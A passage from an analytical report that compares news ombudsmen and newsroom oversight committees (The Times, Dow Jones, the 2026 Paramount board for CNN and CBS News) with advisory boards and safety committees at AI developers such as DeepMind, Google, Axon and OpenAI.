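Finding out why an error happened is harder for an outsider. Sullivan replied to ESPN that a "Twitter mob" cannot demand answers from a newsroom the way an independent critic inside it can, Columbia Journalism Review reports. Michael Getler, who was ombudsman at the Post and then at the public broadcaster PBS, made a similar argument for the European Journalism Observatory. He thought an ombudsman was more likely than an outside critic to persuade editors to explain themselves on the record. Journalists might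 ignore an outsider, but they also paid attention to the ombudsman because they knew their colleagues and readers would see the column.

In 2017, CNN retracted a story about a Senate investigation into Anthony Scaramucci, an associate of Donald Trump. Alicia Shepard, a former NPR ombudsman, called on the network to explain publicly and in detail what had gone wrong, but CNN had no public editor to do it, only a standards editor.

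Getler and Sullivan, who were defending a job they had done, somewhat underrated outside critics. Media reporters at other organisations have sources inside the Times and ESPN and can sometimes find out what happened. But they depend on leaks and can't require anyone to show them a draft or an email. Some ombudsmen, including Sullivan, had no formal power to require this either. The reply to Sulzberger is therefore stronger for ombudsmen with a right to see documents, such as those at RTP, than for those who have only a column.

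Ombudsmen can also be more persistent than critics on social media, who tend to move on when the next mistake comes along. Elizabeth Jensen, then the ombudsman at NPR, told Poynter that she could return to a problem that had gone on too long and keep talking about it, which she did not see as Twitter's role.

On balance, online critics can take over much of an ombudsman's work of receiving complaints, but not the work of investigating them. The argument that these critics make an ombudsman unnecessary is even weaker for an AI developer, because outsiders can see much less of its work than of a newspaper's.

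### Cost or retaliation

For most newspapers, money explains the closures better than retaliation does. Getler writes that the number of American ombudsmen had been falling for several years and dropped much faster after the 2008 recession. Most regional and small news organisations cut the post while they were cutting many others. The Chicago Tribune's last ombudsman, Tim McNulty, took a buyout in August 2008, and the paper never replaced him. The Kansas City Star moved Donovan to its editorial board and made him community engagement editor in 2016, which is unlikely to have been a punishment.

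Jeffrey Dvorkin, NPR's first ombudsman, also thought the decline was "more of an economic issue than anything else", although he considered it a mistake. His opinion carries weight because, as a defender of the role, he had some reason to suspect editors of worse motives.

Cost explains less about the Times and ESPN. Neither gave it as the reason, and the Times was setting up a new office at the same time. Getler, Poynter and Columbia Journalism Review do not connect any of the three closures to a particular finding that had angered management, so the evidence for retaliation is thin. But a newsroom that has to save a salary must still choose which job to cut, and Getler suspected that closing the post appealed to managers because it both saved money and got rid of a "frequent internal pain-in-the-neck". If he was right, an outsider could not tell the two motives apart by looking at the budget.

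Timing would be better evidence of why a post was closed. Editors who close it in a round of layoffs are probably saving money, but those who close it soon after a damaging column, and cut no other jobs, are probably retaliating, as the St. Petersburg Times appears to have done in 1980. The Pentagon cannot cite cost as its reason, because it intended to appoint somebody else to Smith's job.

### Protecting the person and protecting the post

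Newspapers mostly protected the ombudsman from dismissal, not the post from abolition. The New York Times agreed that it could dismiss Clark Hoyt, its public editor, only on narrow grounds, but terms like his did not require it to keep the post, which it abolished in 2017. At ESPN, a ban on dismissal would have made no difference, because Brady's term had already ended when the network abolished the post.

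At Stars and Stripes, the protection covered the post but not the person in it. Congress had created the post, and Smith thought the Pentagon was trying to get around Congress by keeping the position and removing her. If a law requires an ombudsman but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, an employer can also leave the post empty for months and say that the search is continuing.

Protecting an ombudsman's independence can make the position easier to abolish. A non-renewable two-year contract, like the Post's in the mid-1980s, strengthens independence, but each time one ends, the newspaper can close the position without dismissing anybody. No ombudsman has lost a job unfairly, so nobody has an obvious grievance to take to a court or to readers. The CBC's longer, more secure terms give managers fewer such opportunities.

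Portugal's law on RTP covers both risks by requiring the broadcaster to have ombudsmen and barring it from dismissing them during their terms. Parliament could repeal the law, but RTP's managers cannot. A private company can provide some of this protection by giving the decision to a body above the people whom the ombudsman criticises. The Guardian's owner has written the appointment of a readers' editor into its own governance framework, so the newspaper's editor cannot quietly abolish the post. Skydance's promise to the regulator secures an ombudsman at CBS News for only two years.

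## Newsroom oversight committees created to win approval for a takeover

Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman at CBS News when it needed a regulator to approve its merger with Paramount. Other buyers have offered a committee, usually to reassure a family that was reluctant to sell or a government that could block the sale. The committees at The Times of London and The Wall Street Journal could stop the owner from dismissing the editor, which news ombudsmen normally cannot do. Even so, the editor of each newspaper left after agreeing to resign.

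### The Times of London

Rupert Murdoch bought The Times in 1981 and promised its new editor, Harold Evans, editorial independence. The government also insisted on a committee that had to approve, by majority vote, any sacking of an editor. Talking Biz News' *Shafer* (2008) quotes the media critic Jack Shafer as writing that Murdoch started breaking his promises almost immediately. When Evans confronted him, Murdoch allegedly said the promises were "not worth the paper they're written on". He then got rid of Evans without a vote, through what Shafer calls "a big shove and a settlement agreement".

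Murdoch offered a similar arrangement in 2007 while trying to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. Evans and several press watchdogs had already said that the Times version failed to keep Murdoch out of editorial affairs, according to International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors*.

### What the Dow Jones agreement promised

The Bancroft family had controlled Dow Jones for a century and at first turned down Murdoch's $5 billion offer. Editorial independence was a major obstacle, as Associated Press' *Murdoch, Dow Jones Reach Deal on Journal Independence* reported at the time. Family members and trustees with about 37 per cent of the voting stock eventually agreed to support the sale, according to Business Standard's *Dow Jones, News Corp ink merger agreement*. Their condition was that Murdoch's company, News Corp, sign an editorial agreement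 and set up a five-member "special committee" to enforce it.

The agreement protected the committee's members better than most contracts protected ombudsmen. It named the first five members, and after that the committee chose its own. News Corp could object to a candidate within ten business days, but not unreasonably. Only the other members could remove someone, for a serious failure to do the job, a loss of independence or a damaging criminal conviction. A disagreement over a decision did not count as a failure. Each member received $100,000 a year for a job that required at least four meetings.

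News Corp needed the committee's approval to appoint or remove the managing editor in charge of the Journal's news coverage, the editor of its opinion pages, or the managing editor of the Dow Jones Newswires. It also needed approval to reduce any of these editors' authority, or to change their jobs in a way that could amount to "constructive termination", a legal term for making a job so much worse that a resignation counts as a dismissal. Any of the three editors could appeal to the committee in a dispute with the company over these matters, and the committee's ruling was final.

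The committee had an unusually strong right to publish. It could make any decision or report public and have it printed in the Journal. The editor of the opinion pages could refuse to run it there, but the Journal then had to print it in "a prominent location" elsewhere in the same edition. The committee could also see News Corp's records, question its staff, hire lawyers and investigators at the company's expense, and go to court to enforce a decision. Anyone who later bought the Journal would have to accept the same terms.

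But News Corp kept the final word on budgets. The managing editor still reported to the publisher, and News Corp could choose a new publisher without asking the committee.

### How Marcus Brauchli left

Marcus Brauchli was the Journal's managing editor at the time of the sale. The agreement required the company to keep him in that position "unless and until removed in accordance with this Agreement".

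In December 2007 the Journal reported a leadership change at Dow Jones that made Robert Thomson, a News Corp veteran, the paper's publisher and therefore Brauchli's boss. Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008) argues that Thomson transformed the publisher's job and, in doing so, materially changed Brauchli's. If so, News Corp arguably needed the committee's approval then. The committee took no public action, and Brauchli did not tell the members of any problems at their quarterly meeting in February 2008.

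On 21 April Murdoch called each committee member to say that Brauchli was resigning. Brauchli wrote in a memo to the staff that the new owners should be able to pick their own editor. He received compensation for leaving. Because he had resigned, News Corp did not need the committee to approve a dismissal.

The committee at first said that it had questioned Brauchli and that he had assured the members his exit had nothing to do with any "integrity issue" at the Journal. A week later it protested in a chronology, which Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) quotes. The members said that learning of the matter afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", but they had decided that there was no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli and start again. They promised to use their full power over the choice of his successor and to prevent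 a repeat.

### Whether the committee could have stopped it

Brauchli himself offered the best defense of the committee and of News Corp. He said he had not thought he had to report a voluntary resignation to the committee, though he regretted that its members had learned of it so late. In his view, the agreement existed to block commercial or political interference in the Journal's reporting, and the new managers had "scrupulously" avoided any. If he was right, the committee had no interference to stop, and the owners had simply wanted a different editor, as new owners often do.

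The members could also point out that their charter had no procedure for a resignation. Nobody can force an editor to stay at a company he has decided to leave, and a court would have been unlikely to try.

Dean Starkman, who wrote both Columbia Journalism Review articles, replied that the committee's duty was to the newspaper and its readers, not to Brauchli. The agreement's veto covered changes to an editor's authority and duties for any reason, not only political interference, and Starkman thought the changes to Brauchli's job easily met that standard. He also found it hard to believe that the resignation had surprised a committee with three experienced journalists on it, since "the whole world knew Brauchli was under siege".

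Starkman's reading of the text is better, but by 21 April it was probably too late to save Brauchli's job. The committee's main mistake was waiting for him to complain. In December it could have asked what the new publisher would be doing and put the answer in writing. In February it could have questioned other editors as well as Brauchli, who may already have been thinking about leaving.

Shafer blamed the money, calling the members "high-paid flunkies", and thought the committee should be abolished. This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because News Corp could neither remove the members nor stop paying them, and none of their terms ended before the end of 2012. They had far less to fear from the owner than an ordinary ombudsman does, but secure tenure does not by itself make people willing to confront an employer. The members could have refused to accept what had happened at little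 risk to themselves, yet they protested and let it pass.

### The successor and the phone-hacking scandal

News Corp still could not appoint a new managing editor without the committee's approval, and the agreement did not limit the committee's reasons for refusing. On 20 May 2008 Dow Jones announced, with the committee's approval, that the job would go to Robert Thomson, the publisher whose arrival had changed Brauchli's role as managing editor.

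In return, the committee got to rewrite parts of the agreement with News Corp, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (2008). The changes included new rules on when the company had to tell the committee about personnel changes. This addressed the lack of notice, but an editor could still accept money to leave.

Thomson's appointment also made the appeals procedure nearly useless. Only the three senior editors had a right to appeal, and Starkman noted that Thomson, a Murdoch protégé who went on holiday with him, would never complain about Murdoch. Starkman wanted formal, confidential channels for reporters and other editors. The committee's chairman, Thomas Bray, said anybody could already come to the committee because "it's a free country". A reporter who did so would have had no promise of confidentiality and no right to a ruling.

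The committee faced a different test in 2011, when journalists at News Corp's British newspapers were accused of hacking people's phones. Les Hinton, who had run those newspapers for years before taking charge of Dow Jones, resigned. Baker and Saba's *Dow Jones panel concerned about hacking scandal* quotes the committee's statement, which called the allegations "deeply concerning" and evidence of a serious failure of basic standards in parts of News Corp. The members added that they had no reason to believe anything similar had happened at Dow Jones.

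Bray then said the committee had reached this conclusion without an independent investigation. He told the Associated Press that the members could speak only about what they had happened to learn, and added, "We're not a police force." The committee had no duty to investigate newspapers in London. But it had access to Dow Jones's staff and records, and it had money to hire investigators, so it could have checked before it reassured readers about the Journal. The statement may well have been correct, but it was weak independent evidence.

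### The 2026 board for CBS News and CNN

In July 2026, 12 states sued to stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. Their complaint was about competition in film distribution and cable channels, not news. But the deal would put CNN under David Ellison, Paramount's chief executive, whose managers at CBS News already faced accusations of political interference.

Paramount was already discussing an oversight board for CNN before the states sued, according to NewscastStudio's *Paramount considering oversight board for CNN as WBD merger faces scrutiny* (2026). Ari Emanuel, a business partner of Ellison, proposed one on television in August, "so that everybody's calm" about the Ellison family's control of CNN and CBS, as Darcy reports in *Ellison's CNN Board Game* (2026). CNN's president, Mark Thompson, had separately suggested the same idea, according to Tani (2026),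 in *CNN president pitches giving network an editorial board*. Thompson wanted to protect the newsroom, while Emanuel wanted to calm the merger's critics, which a weak board could do without protecting the newsroom.

Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota wanted Paramount to sell CNN, which would have removed the need for an oversight board. "We were unable to achieve that," Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Done and dusted*. The settlement the states announced on 21 September instead required a five-member News Editorial Independence Board. A federal court approved the settlement on 30 September, and the takeover closed within a week.

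Paramount's directors choose all five members of the oversight board for CNN and CBS News, according to *Can Paramount's CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?* (Katz, 2026). The board is supposed to protect both newsrooms from the influence of owners and shareholders, including funds tied to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi that were to put $24 billion into the deal. The directors may well appoint good people, but they represent those same owners and shareholders. News Corp had less control over who joined the Dow Jones committee.

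Accounts differ on whom the board reports to. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN “independence board” is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* says it answers to Paramount's directors. Sharyn Alfonsi, the former 60 Minutes correspondent, writes that it reports to the company's chief compliance officer. Either way, its findings go to someone inside the company. Alfonsi adds that the board has no say over who leads CBS News or CNN, has no jurisdiction over editorial decisions and cannot compel anyone to do anything. She wants the board to be required to report its findings publicly, which suggests that the settlement does not require it to.

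Alfonsi contrasts this with the "real, binding authority" of the Dow Jones committee. She is right about the written powers, but the comparison makes the older committee look more effective than it was, since it failed to protect the first editor who needed it.

The two arrangements also differ in who can enforce them. The Dow Jones committee could itself sue News Corp under a private contract. The 2026 board exists because of a settlement with state governments. Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation doubts that attorneys general or courts could hold Paramount to account for what the board does without interfering in the news themselves. He also asks what would happen when officials with opposing political views inherit the same powers. His concern is reasonable, especially as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the board would "ensure independent, objective, fact-based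 reporting". Government officials should not decide which reporting is objective. They could more safely enforce rules about appointments, terms and publication, because a court can check those without judging news stories.

The rest of the settlement has more precise penalties. The company must pay $30 million for each film it falls short of a yearly quota, and it may also have to sell the Miramax studio, according to a summary by NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general. The summary lists the news board among the "additional terms" and mentions no penalty for neglecting it. This is understandable in an antitrust case, and Bonta defended the settlement on antitrust grounds. *Paramount Strikes Deal With State AGs* (Blake, 2026) reports that he said the settlement resolved the states' concerns "in every market alleged in our case" and was not a vote of support for the merger.

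Paramount defends the merger by saying that the newsrooms will benefit and that its executives will leave them alone. Jeffrey Kessler, one of its lawyers, told Columbia Journalism Review that CNN would be "healthier". When an interviewer asked Ellison after the takeover about editorial decisions at the two networks, he said they were a conversation for "Mark" and "Bari", meaning Mark Thompson at CNN and Bari Weiss at CBS News (Knapp, *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of Editorial Decisions*, 2026).

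That is a sensible division of labour, but the company chooses who holds Mark's and Bari's jobs. On 5 October it announced that Mark Thompson and Bari Weiss would run the two newsrooms separately (Knapp, 2026, *Here's Skydance's New Leadership Team*). The oversight board played no known part in the decision. After the merger, the A.V. Club's *Ellison insists CNN will remain independent, just like CBS* described the board as one Ellison had promised to appoint.

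### How a company can avoid a veto

Even when a committee can veto an editor's dismissal, the owner can often get the same result in another way, most simply by paying the editor to resign. The Dow Jones agreement was supposed to protect the newspaper, but it relied on Brauchli to object, and he could accept compensation instead. An editor who wants to leave on good terms, with money and a reference, has little reason to ask a committee for help.

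Reorganisation is slower but harder to challenge. An owner can appoint a more active boss above the editor, cut the budget or give some of the editor's duties to another department. Each step may look like ordinary management. The Dow Jones agreement partly covered this with its clause on constructive termination, but somebody still had to decide when a series of small changes amounted to termination. An AI developer that gave an outside board a veto over firing its head of safety could similarly get around the veto, for instance by moving the safety tests to a team that reports to the head of products.

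Better-drafted rules would help. They could require the company to notify the committee before discussing a departure with a protected editor, and to get its approval for any payment. They could let the committee interview the editor in private and publish its own account of why the editor was leaving, and ban severance terms that forbid the editor to take part. They could also let the committee review any change to the editor's boss, budget or duties, and hear complaints from more junior staff.

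But owners sometimes have good reasons to replace an editor, and a committee that could block every departure and reorganisation would end up running part of the company. A short compulsory delay, followed by a public explanation, would be a reasonable compromise. Murdoch could still have replaced Brauchli under such a rule, but the committee would have known before Brauchli agreed to go.

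## Outside advisory boards at AI developers

The outsiders on an AI company's advisory board usually have other jobs, so they depend less on the company for income than a news ombudsman does on the news organization. But they meet only a few times a year and can only advise, whereas the Dow Jones committee had a veto.

DeepMind Health, the hospital software unit of the AI developer DeepMind, had a panel of independent reviewers from 2016. Google announced an ethics council on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board until most of its members resigned in June 2022. OpenAI introduced a council on well-being in October 2025. Axon is not an AI developer in the same sense as the other three companies, but its board had the most public confrontation with its company.

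### What the companies agreed to

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) explained its terms in its second annual report. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, gave the terms of Google's council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The best account of Axon's board is the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), which nine members signed as they left. OpenAI described its council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). A dash in the table means the source does not give the term.

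| Board | Who appoints | Term | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health reviewers | DeepMind has the final say | One year at first, up to three, possibly longer | Broad; can hire outside experts at DeepMind's expense | Annual report; five working days' notice of anything else | DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel |
| Google's council | Google | The rest of 2019, with four meetings | — | Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions | Walker |
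| Axon's ethics board | — | — | Products that Axon was only considering, as well as those it was making | Public reports | Policing Project |
| OpenAI's council | OpenAI | — | Regular meetings, including with the teams it advises | — | OpenAI |

DeepMind's reviewers had the strongest terms. They did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they chose their own lawyers and technical experts. At first they worked unpaid to show their independence. As the work grew, they decided this could not last and proposed paying the chair more than the other reviewers, who would each get £6,157 a year, a sum few people would soften a report to keep.

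The panel's weak point was how reviewers were appointed. Its chair and a DeepMind representative nominated new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI made the final decision. A first appointment lasted only a year, so the company could probably have removed a difficult reviewer by not renewing the appointment. The notice period was more reasonable, because it gave DeepMind time to prepare a reply but no power to stop publication.

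### DeepMind Health: a panel that published and was then wound up

DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses at London's Royal Free hospital to signs of sudden kidney damage. It used a standard National Health Service formula and, at that stage, no AI. The app was controversial because it gave patients' records to a company whose parent, Alphabet, also owned Google. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had chosen reviewers "who could be angry and critical" and had given them full access to its work.

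The reviewers published their first report in July 2017, a day after Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by giving DeepMind patients' details to test the app. The reviewers had commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that the hospital was in charge of the data and that DeepMind had only processed it on the hospital's behalf. This suited DeepMind because it put most of the legal responsibility on the hospital, but the regulator took the same view.

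The second report, in June 2018, shows the advantage of being able to publish more than once. The reviewers used it to check what DeepMind had done about their earlier complaints. They had asked for future contracts with public bodies to be made public, and DeepMind had since put two new hospital agreements on its website. They had also criticised its efforts to involve patients and the public. This time they had an outside specialist examine that work, and reported that it had improved more than any other area. They still objected that DeepMind paid its patient advisers in shop vouchers instead of cash, which was hardest on the poorest advisers.

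The panel could also be lenient. It said that DeepMind had dealt with some minor security weaknesses and needed no further audit that year, although DeepMind's printed reply listed several of the fixes as still "planned". The panel's decision was defensible because DeepMind had said that other features of the design already reduced these risks, but a stricter reviewer would have waited for the fixes to be finished.

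Its most important criticism concerned Alphabet. The reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to break its promises, or if a new chief executive abandoned them. They recommended finding a way to keep public commitments in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King replied that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

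Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the Streams team would join Google. The panel ended with the move. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quotes the explanation that the panel had been designed to oversee a British company, and the unit was about to become part of a global one. That is a weak reason to abolish the panel rather than redesign it, because a larger owner with more data needs at least as much scrutiny.

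Techzine, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the reviewers and DeepMind had argued about access to information, how binding the panel's recommendations were, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. The dispute over access is hard to reconcile with the "full access" that DeepMind advertised in 2017. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that Google discussed restructuring the panel before dropping it, and that the reviewers were to publish a final report on the lessons they had learned.

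The reviewers had warned that DeepMind's owner could undo its voluntary commitments, and the panel was one of them. Like most newspapers with an ombudsman, DeepMind had given its critics considerable freedom but had not promised to keep their positions. None of this proves that Google misused patients' data or closed the panel to silence it.

### Google's council: over before it could do much

Google's council had eight members, including a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google wanted their advice on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

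The choice of members caused trouble at once. Within a week, one had pulled out and Google's staff had petitioned against another, according to Time's *Google AI ethics council scrapped*. Mobile World Live reports that the economist, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was resigning because he did not think the council was the "right forum" for this work. On 4 April Google said the council could not work as Google had wanted "in the current environment". It promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions but did not name a new board.

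Google wanted a range of political views on the council, a reasonable aim for a board that advises on contested questions. Its mistake was to announce the full membership before its own staff and many outside critics had a chance to question the choices. If outsiders had interviewed the candidates before they were appointed, as happens with RTP's nominees, some people at Google would still have been unhappy, but the objections would have come up before the council began meeting.

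The episode shows how easily a company can end a board that exists only because of an announcement. Google needed nobody's agreement to close the council, and did so by adding a note to the original blog post. The episode is little evidence of whether such a council can influence a company, because this one had no time to give advice.

### Axon: an ethics board that resigned

In its early years, Axon's advisory board met twice a year and included academics, digital rights advocates and police officers, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. One member, Jeremy Gillula, told MuckRock that the board could not directly affect policy.

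Even so, Axon followed the board's advice several times. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it in police cameras, and Axon held off on adding it. The board later had strong reservations about a tool for collecting evidence from social media, partly because people might send the police faked videos. Axon removed the tool from its Axon Citizen product, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Most ombudsmen could not point to changes this substantial. The board may have won them more easily because it gave its advice before Axon had sold the products widely.

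The board then spent more than a year considering a plan for drones armed with Tasers. In the proposed trial, police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. The majority knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and the board began work on a public report.

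A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger idea. He wanted to put Taser drones and live-streaming surveillance cameras in schools and other public places. The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023) quotes him comparing the drones to the sprinklers that help firefighters. The board had never considered the drones as an answer to mass shootings. Before the announcement, its members pleaded with Axon to hold back, but Smith went ahead on 2 June.

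On 6 June nine members resigned. They wrote that they had accepted being "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had broken its commitment to consult them. The vote count supports this explanation. Only eight people had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had not voted against it.

Smith said he had wanted to start a public discussion. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports his regret that the members left before Axon could answer their technical questions. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, replied that any drone was at least a couple of years away, so there was no emergency to justify "jumping over the head of the board". Friedman had the better argument, because Smith could have asked the board about schools first and still had his public discussion a month later.

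MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. The resignations probably helped, but they were not the only pressure. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director had been on the board, also thanked the many people who had objected on social media. It described the plan as thwarted "for now". By September 2023 Axon had bought a company that made military drones.

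Axon now has an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which dates from 2022 and includes community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* states that the council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year". If Axon chooses those products, it can keep the most controversial one away from the council without rejecting the council's advice.

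In December 2025 Axon returned to facial recognition. About 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, tried body cameras that could recognise some 7,000 people on police watch lists, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith called this early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. That may be true, and an ethics board should be willing to change its mind when the evidence changes. But Friedman, who led the board that examined the question in 2019, had to ask through a reporter for Axon to publish its tests.

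### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025. The eight members, mostly specialists in psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology, were to advise the company on ChatGPT and its video app, Sora. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote. That is fair, since nobody elected the council either. But OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how long members would serve, whether it could dismiss them, or whether they could publish their advice.

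The council has affected some details of the product. Before it formally existed, OpenAI asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said the company was also working with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI is the only source for these examples, and in each one the experts helped with something the company already wanted to do.

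The council faced a harder test over adult mode, which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on X hours after the company introduced the council. He hadn't warned his employees, so he is unlikely to have asked the council.

The council's members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them on the plan in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead anyway.

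The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's system for estimating ages had at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let about 12 million of them into erotic chats.

OpenAI did not go ahead, at least not then. It had first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved the date to early 2026, and in March it postponed the launch indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons besides the council's objections:

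- Some investors thought the product would earn too little to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.
- Some employees doubted that it fitted the company's mission.
- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out.
- OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

It is therefore hard to give the council much of the credit. It had objected in January, but the company changed course only after technical and commercial problems had mounted. Still, OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding, which suggests that the council's argument had some effect, since emotional dependence had been one of its two main concerns. In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia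 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The public learned of the council's unanimous advice from a newspaper, much as it learned of the BBC memo. Until then, readers of OpenAI's announcements would have known that a panel of experts was advising the company on well-being, but not that every member opposed one of its most widely discussed plans. When an advisory board cannot publish its advice, its existence can make a product look safer than its members think it is.

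Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford among the council's original eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only the other six. Johansen now works for OpenAI as its head of policy on mental health and well-being in its products. She may do more good there than as an adviser, but members who know the company might hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A temporary job ban like the CBC's would reduce this problem.

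### What a public resignation can and cannot do

Resigning in public is the only form of publication that a company cannot easily prevent. An outside adviser also gives up less by resigning than an ombudsman does. Dorothy Smiljanich gave up her job at the St. Petersburg Times, whereas Friedman and his colleagues gave up part-time roles.

It was also fast. Axon's board could publish reports, but it had only just begun one on the drones when Smith made his announcement, and an annual report would have come far too late. Four days after the announcement, the nine members published a statement telling the public how the board had voted, what it had advised and how Axon had ignored it.

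How much outsiders learn from a resignation depends on what the person is free to explain and when they leave. The Axon members could describe in some detail a project that sounded confidential. An adviser bound by a strict non-disclosure agreement might be able to say only that they have left, and outsiders would have to guess why. Acquisti could say that he disliked the design of Google's council, but he had no inside knowledge to share because the council had not started its work.

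The main drawback of leaving a board is losing access. The members who left Axon's board wrote that it had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of making next. They had used that view to inform lawmakers and the public as well as Axon. In 2025, Friedman was commenting on the facial recognition trial as an outsider.

If the members who object most strongly resign, the company keeps those who agree with it and can still say that it has an independent board. Axon had only three or four members left after nine resigned, too few for that claim to be very convincing. The danger would be greater if two or three people left a board of twelve, because few outsiders would notice.

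Finally, the threat of resignation may give a group some influence for years, but that influence ends once the members resign. This is a good reason to save resignation for the most serious cases, and it may be why the reports on adult mode mention no member of OpenAI's council leaving in protest. Staying was defensible, since the launch had not happened and the members could keep arguing against it, but staying silently also let OpenAI keep using their names.

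DeepMind's reviewers criticised the company in print without giving up their posts or their access, and came back a year later to see what had changed. That was a better option than Axon's board had, but it would have been too slow for a surprise like Smith's, because the reviewers' main outlet was an annual report and anything else required a week's notice. Axon's board needed the right to publish its 8 to 4 vote on the day of Smith's announcement. Its members could then have told the public that they opposed even a small trial, and decided separately whether to keep working with the company.

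## Safety officers, board committees and staff reporting channels at AI developers

People inside an AI developer see far more than outside advisers, who see only what the company chooses to show them. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can also stop a release, which is more power than an ombudsman has over a news story. But almost nobody inside an AI developer has a right to publish what they find.

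### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Kolter said in an interview in Fortune (2025) that the committee's work went beyond threats to humanity's existence, to "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

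A year later the committee's powers became harder to withdraw. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and each set conditions before agreeing not to object. Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the California Attorney General (2025) put similar ones in a signed memorandum:

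- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The committee can require safety measures, or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
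- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

Google closed its ethics council with a note on a blog post. OpenAI would have much more trouble closing this committee, because it cannot end the California memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute.

The conditions protect the committee better than they protect its members. Neither document gives the chair a fixed term or limits the grounds for replacing him. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. In autumn 2026, nine of that board's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring.

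Neither document requires the committee to publish anything. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, but it writes that report itself.

### The committee's record so far

The best evidence of what the committee has done is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up releases many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter had some interest in making the committee look effective, but he was under oath. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the delays happened.

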